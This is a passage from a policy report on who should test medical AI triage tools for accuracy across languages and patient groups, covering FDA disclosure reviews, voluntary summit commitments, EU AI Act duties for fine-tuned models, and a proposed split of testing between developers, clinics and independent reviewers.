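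| FDA paper on generative AI | Possible ways to assess and monitor devices | Discussion only |

### What authorised devices disclose

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises, and several teams have reviewed those for AI products. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 devices from 2015 to 2020. Only 37 had publicly reported testing at more than one site, and 17 reported considering performance by demographic group.

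Later reviews covered more devices but examined different questions. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Study participants' race or ethnicity was reported for only 3.6% of the devices, and their ages were not reported for 82%. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Of those 505, 145 (29%) had data by sex and 117 (23%) addressed age groups.

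These figures can't show whether disclosure has improved, because each team measured something different. They may also understate how much testing the companies do, since a company can give the FDA results that don't appear in the public summary. But a clinic choosing a product can't see those results, so for most of these devices it would have to ask the maker how well the product works for older patients or women.

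### Voluntary commitments

AI companies agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), they committed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing across under-represented languages and cultures. The participants included leading international developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam and Soket (Outlook Business, *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*).

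Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* welcomes the second commitment as a clear, though nonbinding, requirement to evaluate models in many languages. The wording quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* is weaker. It commits organisations and governments to work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for such evaluations. A company could keep its promise by helping to build a Swahili dataset, without publishing its own model's Swahili score.

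There is little public evidence of what individual signatories have done as a result. OpenAI released IndQA before the summit, so it doesn't count as such evidence. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments in its advice on testing for dangerous biological and cyber abilities. It noted that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, and recommended reporting results for each language rather than a combined score. It also suggested testing priority languages in full and setting a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. This is realistic about cost, but the languages in which models tend to be weakest would get the least testing. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI promises to track whether participants keep the commitments from this and earlier summits.

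Voluntary guidance for hospitals deals more directly with local testing. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, whether they looked for relevant biases, and how the hospital can validate the tool on a sample that represents its own setting. It also recommends that hospitals monitor tools after purchase. The guidance is not a condition of accreditation, and it leaves pass marks and sample sizes to each hospital.

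### Who must test an adapted model

Suppose an AI company sells a general model, and the triage developer fine-tunes it and sells the assistant to clinics in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a general system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The triage developer would therefore be responsible for meeting Articles 10 and 15 once the postponed rules apply.

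Fine-tuning would not normally make the developer responsible for the general model as well. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes July 2025 guidance on when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The suggested threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than the triage developer would use. The AI company keeps its own duties, which for the most powerful models include evaluations. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes those additional duties as dealing with systemic risks, so the evaluations wouldn't necessarily reveal that a model misreads symptoms in Swahili.

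The July 2026 amendments specify that in such cases the AI company must give the developer technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The AI company can avoid this duty by clearly stating that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model, which gives the developer another way to get the same help.

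The clinics have fewer duties. Under Article 26, they must follow the instructions, monitor the assistant, and make sure any input data they control suit its purpose. They don't have to measure its accuracy on their own patients before using it. Their duties are less clear if the assistant was sold for English messages and they use it for Swahili ones. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) lists a change of intended purpose among the substantial modifications that can bring new duties. It is debatable whether sending Swahili messages to unchanged software counts as modifying it.

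In the United States, the company that seeks authorisation for a device must provide the evidence. This system is less suited to hospitals that build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that Congress should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

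### Who should have the duty to test

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties between the companies in the chain according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. All three give the triage developer a large share. It can retrain the assistant, it can foresee that Swahili-speaking patients will use a product it markets to them, and it earns money from the sale. One well-designed test by the developer could also serve hundreds of clinics. But the developer has an interest in a good result, and it doesn't have messages from clinics that haven't yet bought the product. Its figures can also mislead without any dishonesty, as Epic's did.

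The clinics have the messages, and they control how nurses respond to a flag. Only a test at the clinics would detect a bad microphone or a nurse who ignores warnings. The main objections to making clinics responsible for testing are that small ones can't afford much of it and usually can't fix the problems they find. If the law placed the whole duty on clinics, a developer could also sell an untested product and blame the clinic when it failed.

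An independent body has no stake in selling the product, and it can keep test messages private and compare rival products on the same cases. Mukundan and colleagues want independent review of a "Validity Case", a document that links each claim about a system to its evidence and to the uses that evidence supports. If the evidence falls short, the institution must narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions.

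Finding enough qualified reviewers is difficult. The EU delayed its rules partly because progress in setting up national arrangements for assessment was slow. Even when the rules apply, outside assessment for Annex III uses will be limited to biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and other providers will assess their own systems. Independent reviewers may also struggle to keep up with models that change every few months.

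The developer is best placed to test every language and group it advertises the assistant for, and an independent body could check those results on private test sets. The clinics would then need only a smaller test on their own messages before relying on the assistant. Regulators could require the developer to pay for that local test, which would answer much of the objection about cost.

Neither the EU AI Act nor the FDA's guidance currently requires a clinic to run a local test, so clinics have to secure one through their contract with the developer. They could ask for results by language and age group, a trial period before they pay in which the assistant runs without staff seeing its output, notice of every model update, and the right to cancel if the assistant fails.
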